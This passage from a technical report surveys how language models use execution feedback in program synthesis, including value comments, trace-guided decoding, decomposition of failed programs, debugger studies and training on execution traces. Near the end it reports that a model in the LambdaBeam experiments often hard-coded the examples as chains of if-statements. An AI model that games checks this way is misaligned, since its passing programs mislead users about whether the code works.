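3. The search removes duplicates and simplifies lines that share a part. `b.split()` becomes `v3`, and the other two lines become `v3[-1]` and `v3[0]`.
4. The search adds every surviving line to the program, with its value on each example as a comment.

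The model then receives this program:

| Line | Value in the comment |
|---|---|
| `v1 = a[0]` | "1" |
| `v2 = a.split()` | ["1", "2", "3"] |
| `v3 = b.split()` | ["2", "3"] |
| `v4 = v3[-1]` | "3" |
| `v5 = v3[0]` | "2" |

The next line can use any of these variables. `v2[0] + v4` gives "13", so the search stops and deletes the lines that the answer doesn't use. The prompt works much like CrossBeam's store of values, except that nobody has trained a network to choose from it. By choosing which variables to use, the model also serves as a value function.

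The comments can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the code. When asked for the initials of "Large--Language--Model", GPT-4o split the text at each hyphen and took the first letter of every piece. This fails because a double hyphen produces an empty string. Once the prompt showed the list with its empty strings, the model added a condition to skip them.

Verbruggen and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tasks, leaving out tasks that GPT-4o solved in all five quick attempts. This left 238 spreadsheet tasks from PROSE, 94 string tasks from the SyGuS competition, 170 string tasks from Playgol, 211 list tasks, and 268 general Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, used without their written descriptions.

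With the comments, one search did better than four separate attempts at the whole program on every set except the lists, where it is often hard to guess from the examples which intermediate values would be useful. Removing the comments eliminated most of the benefit, and one search then did about as well as four attempts.

The main comparison included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model explains its plan before writing code, and self-debugging, in which it revises a complete program up to eight times after seeing its errors. Within-prompt search came first on three of the five sets and second on the other two. Each method had a budget of about eight programs, which is only a rough measure of computation. A written explanation counted as one program regardless of length, and the budget did not account for the growing prompt, which contains a value for every line and every example.

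Verbruggen and colleagues also tried a search with a separate prompt that rated each new line as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". This search used about twice as many output tokens as within-prompt search but gained more from extra proposals per step. It also did better on the SyGuS tasks, where long strings can be split in many ways and the resulting fragments cluttered the shared prompt used by within-prompt search.

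Because old lines stay in the prompt, the model can ignore a bad idea and return to an earlier one. It did so in about 10% of problems. In one task, the correct output was True for the lists ["r", "g"] and ["a", "b"] but False for ["r", "r"] and ["a", "b"]. The model first compared the lengths of the lists, and the comment showed "True" for both examples. In the next round it compared the number of distinct elements, which was correct.

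The method handles only straight-line code, although a line may contain a list comprehension. In small trials, older and smaller models did much worse, either because they didn't write one line at a time or because they couldn't use the comments.

### A trace for every new line

Most coding tasks come with a written description as well as examples, and the description makes them much easier. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests program synthesis in Datalog, a logic-based query language. Claude Opus 5, given a description and one example, solved 75.7% of the tasks, while symbolic synthesizers that learned from examples solved at most 36.0%.

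*Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (Lavon, Katz and Wolf, 2025) presents EG-CFG, a system for tasks that have both a description and tests. Before each new line, the model writes three possible continuations of the program, each two to eight lines long. If a continuation breaks off in the middle of a statement, EG-CFG adds Python's empty statement, `pass`, or deletes lines from the end until the code can run. It runs each continuation on all the tests, records a trace of the executed lines and variable values, and adds the traces to the prompt for the next line.

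The model computes two probabilities for each possible next token w, one from the ordinary prompt and one from the prompt with the traces. EG-CFG combines them as

log p(w) = log p(w | code) + γ [log p(w | code, traces) − log p(w | code)]

and picks the token with the highest score. The number γ sets the strength of the guidance. At γ = 0 the traces have no effect, at γ = 1 the model simply uses the prompt with the traces, and above 1 the formula exaggerates the difference that the traces make.

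Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the traces raise the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.4 and lower that of the second from 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 1 the second token still wins. With γ = 3 the scores, converted back from logarithms, are

0.2 × (0.4 / 0.2)³ = 1.6

0.8 × (0.6 / 0.8)³ ≈ 0.34

so the first token wins. The tokens within a line all use the same traces, and EG-CFG makes new ones when the line is complete.

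The next table shows results on MBPP and MBPP-ET, which has the same tasks with more tests. DeepSeek-V3 is a large model, and the small model has 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model and method | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary prompt | 82.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MapCoder | 87.2% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, EG-CFG | 96.6% | 73.0% |
| Small model, ordinary prompt | 49.4% | 42.6% |
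| Small model, EG-CFG | 83.2% | 59.8% |
| Small model, one continuation instead of several | 58.2% | 43.6% |
| Small model, γ fixed at 1 | 75.2% | 48.2% |
| Small model, final values instead of full traces | 76.4% | 51.2% |

MapCoder, the strongest competing system in this test, uses several agents that write and revise complete programs. EG-CFG outperformed it by 9.4 percentage points on MBPP and by 3.4 on MBPP-ET. On HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, the two systems tied at 96.95%, but EG-CFG led by 5.5 points when the tasks had extra tests.

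Some of EG-CFG's gain comes from repeated attempts. The system tries two prompts, six sampling temperatures, four continuation lengths and four values of γ, up to 192 settings, and returns the first program that passes the tests. Fixing γ at 1 also leaves fewer settings to try, so the fall from 83.2% to 75.2% may partly reflect fewer attempts. Lavon and colleagues ran the settings in parallel, but DeepSeek-V3 still took an average of 271 seconds per task, about the same as MapCoder. LPW, which plans first and then debugs, took 88 seconds and solved 84.0% of the MBPP tasks.

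### New tasks from failed programs

*LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (Khan, Gulwani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes SymLLM, a system that keeps the useful parts of a failed program and turns the rest into a smaller task. In one example, the user wants "17 Bruce Pl, East Kilbride, Glasgow G75 0PU" shortened to "17 Bruce Pl, G75 0PU", but the model's first program wrongly includes the city. SymLLM can then continue in several ways.

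| Strategy | What it keeps | What the model has to write next |
|---|---|---|
| Forward1 | the first step, which splits the address at the commas | a program from the pieces to the desired output |
| ForwardAll | the whole program | a program from its wrong output to the desired one |
| Backward1 | the last step, which joins two strings with a comma | one program for the street and one for the postcode |
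| IfThenElse | the whole program, for examples it gets right | a program for the other examples and a condition to choose between them |

IfThenElse doesn't apply to the address task because the first program fails on every example. Forward1 and ForwardAll resemble ExeDec's updates because the values from one piece of code become the input to the next task, but the original input is no longer available. If the failed program had returned only the street, ForwardAll could not have recovered the postcode.

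Backward1 needs the values that the last step should have received. PROSE derives such values with hand-written reverse rules. SymLLM uses the language model to generate candidate values, here "17 Bruce Pl" and "G75 0PU", and then runs the last step on them to check that they give the desired output.

Khan and colleagues divided each of 327 string tasks into shown and held-out examples in 18 different ways. They discarded every version that GPT-4o solved on its first attempt or in four rounds of revision, which left 665 versions. Each strategy then had one chance to repair a failed program, and the repaired program had to be correct on the held-out examples too. ForwardAll solved 115, Forward1 solved 86 and Backward1 solved 82. Together they solved 210, or 31.6%, with at most six model calls per task. With Excel formulas instead of Python, they solved 223 of 1,134.

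These numbers probably overstate the advantage over ordinary revision. Revision had just failed on all 665 tasks, partly by bad luck, so five more attempts at the whole program would have solved some of them too. Khan and colleagues don't report that comparison. Many of the 665 are also versions of the same task.

IfThenElse was less successful. In 221 cases, the first program was right on some of the shown examples but not all. The model found a program for the remaining examples in 43 of these cases and a suitable condition in 25. A condition based on two or three examples may also not hold for others.

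### Running lines or finished programs

Coding agents usually write a complete program or make a substantial edit, run the tests, and revise the code, much as SED does for Karel programs. This takes far fewer runs than checking every new line, but an early mistake can make many later lines wrong before any test fails.

Even simple feedback on complete programs can help. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 46.7% of HumanEval in one attempt and 57.3% when it could run and revise its code. A code-specialized Qwen model of the same size improved from 81.5% to 85.1%. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) gave models only a judge's verdict on their solutions to competition problems, not the test inputs or outputs. For the four models in that experiment, revising the code after each verdict gave larger gains than having the model assess and revise its written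 plan.

Giving a model feedback while it writes code can be more efficient than waiting until the code is complete, if a checker can judge unfinished code reliably. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) compared the two approaches using an 8-billion-parameter model and the same number of tokens for each. On one benchmark, about 93% of outputs were valid when the model retried as soon as part of the output broke a rule, compared with about 88% when it repeatedly generated complete outputs. These rules concern the structure of the output, and the system doesn't run any code.

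Running unfinished code gives a less reliable signal, because a partial program can fail tests that it would pass once finished. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies Sequential Monte Carlo, the search used by Ellis and colleagues, to language models, and weights partial programs mainly by their results on unit tests. Scoring only the unfinished code often led the search into dead ends. Estimating how each partial program might continue raised HumanEval accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points for three 7-billion-parameter models.

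Stronger models need less of this help because they can often work out the values themselves. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock et al., 2026) reports that earlier models correctly predicted the output of short Python functions in 46% to 81% of cases, and recent reasoning models in 93% to 98%. The paper then measures how much a debugger, which can pause a program at any line and show its variables, still helps.

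Daxerer and colleagues put 610 single-line errors into solutions to programming puzzles and asked three agents to find them. In one condition, the agents had only the code and a description of the problem. In another, they could also run the program or step through it in a debugger. In the third, the prompt told them to do so. The researchers also rewrote the programs, for example by restructuring loops, so that the agents couldn't rely on remembered solutions.

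Using the code alone, the agents found 96.7% to 99.9% of the errors in the rewritten programs. When encouraged to use the tools, the weakest agent, based on Luna 6, improved from 96.7% to 98.8%, and one based on Qwen 3.8 improved from 97.9% to 99.2%. The strongest, based on Sol 6.1, stayed at 99.9%. Using the tools multiplied token use by 14.7 to 27 and cost by 3.4 to 5.

When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on these programs. They more often ran the program on inputs they chose, or didn't run it at all. This produced most of the improvement, with gains of 1.5 points for Luna 6 and 1.3 for Qwen 3.8.

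The test is limited evidence about synthesis because finding one wrong line in a short program is easier than writing the program, especially with a precise description. Scores near 100% also leave little room for improvement, and the agents don't have equal budgets. None of these experiments compares line-by-line and whole-program feedback for a frontier model with equal budgets. They do suggest that on short programs, a strong model gains little from seeing the value of every line and gets most of the benefit of execution feedback from running the program occasionally.

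An agent can also choose which intermediate values to inspect. In *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes complete Python programs for families of visual puzzles. Each program returns an answer along with diagnostics, such as the period of a repeating pattern and how clearly it repeats. The model revises the program using these values, the errors and the results on labeled training images, so feedback on a whole program can include more than a pass or a fail. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 76.1%, compared with 66.8% for the same model with visual tools but without the saved programs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnostics.

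### Training on execution traces

If models can predict what code does, training them on records of real execution should make them better at it. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained partly on such records. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions, as well as solutions to competition problems and the tests of about 21,000 software environments. Before and after each line, they recorded the local variables. The list program from earlier in this report would give a trace like this, where ".." marks a value that hasn't changed:

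| Line that runs | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| `x1 = [x ** 2 for x in x0]` | x0: .., x1: [25, 9, 16] |
| `x2 = sorted(x1)` | x0: .., x1: .., x2: [9, 16, 25] |

*Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the result as a simulator that predicts the next line to run and the state it will produce. The training objective is close to ExeDec's subgoal prediction, except that the program is usually given. With suitable prompting, Code World Model can also start from a description or a few assertions, predict a trace for a function that hasn't been written yet, and assemble the function from the predicted lines. The FAIR team presents this only as an early example.

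Code World Model predicts the outputs of short functions with 94.3% accuracy on CRUXEval, a standard test of this skill. It also solves 65.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, when it generates several solutions and submits the highest-ranked one. These scores don't show how much the traces helped, because the model also trained on three million recordings of agents working on software and then went through reinforcement learning. The survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) cites experiments in which adding traces and executable environments to the training data improved later coding performance.

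High scores on output prediction can also be misleading. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) notes that models score near the maximum on the original CRUXEval examples but do much worse when the inputs change. If a model could reliably simulate the code, changing the inputs should affect its score much less.

Later work has changed the form of the traces. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) turns about 80 million of them into explanations in ordinary language, which are closer to the way models reason. It then rewards the model for predicting outputs correctly. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict the state after a debugger command, such as running to a chosen line, instead of always predicting the next line.

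### Side effects, slow programs and weak tests

DeepCoder's operations never change an existing value, but Python's often do. Suppose v3 is ["2", "3"] and a search adds two alternative lines, `v4 = v3.pop()` and `v5 = v3[-1]`. The first removes "3" from the list, so the second gives "2". If the search later deletes the first line because the answer doesn't use v4, the second gives "3" and the finished program behaves differently than it did during the search. A search that runs alternatives side by side therefore has to give each one its own copy of the data, or at least run the final program again to check it.

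Other lines delete files, send messages or change a database. Running three speculative continuations of such a program could do damage that later edits couldn't undo, so agents usually run code in an isolated container. Predicting the results avoids this danger, but the Python traces used to train Code World Model leave out global variables and external side effects, so the model doesn't learn from them what such lines do.

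Line-by-line feedback takes a long time when programs are slow to run. Suppose a program takes 30 seconds to load its data, and a system like EG-CFG runs three possible continuations on three tests before writing each of ten lines. That makes 90 runs, which take 45 minutes if they happen one after another. Running only the finished program on the three tests takes 90 seconds. Saving the loaded data between runs would help. A model that predicts the values a run would produce could also skip some runs, but its predictions might be wrong.

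All of these methods also depend on the tests. EG-CFG solves 96.6% of MBPP tasks with the standard tests but 73.0% with the extended tests, so many of its programs pass the tests they were built around and fail on other inputs. Tests can also be wrong. Lavon and colleagues examined the 17 MBPP tasks that EG-CFG failed with DeepSeek-V3 and found that nine had invalid tests and that the system's code for those nine was correct.

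More feedback gives a model more opportunities to overfit the visible examples. In an extreme case, the language model in the LambdaBeam experiments often wrote programs that just listed the examples in a chain of if-statements. Liu and colleagues take one precaution against overfitting. Each saved program has a rule for when to trust its answer, and they refit this rule with each training task left out in turn to check whether it still works on that task. These checks don't change the program itself, so they can't detect whether it overfits the training images, but the separate test questions can.

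Another remedy is to ask for more informative examples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities as a starting estimate of which program the user wants, and updates the estimate after each example. It then chooses the next input to ask about. In the name-shortening task from the start of this report, "Yoshua Bengio" would be a useful choice because the two rival programs give different outputs for it. On the CodeARC benchmark, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the language model alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. The method requires a person or an existing program to provide the right output for every input it chooses.
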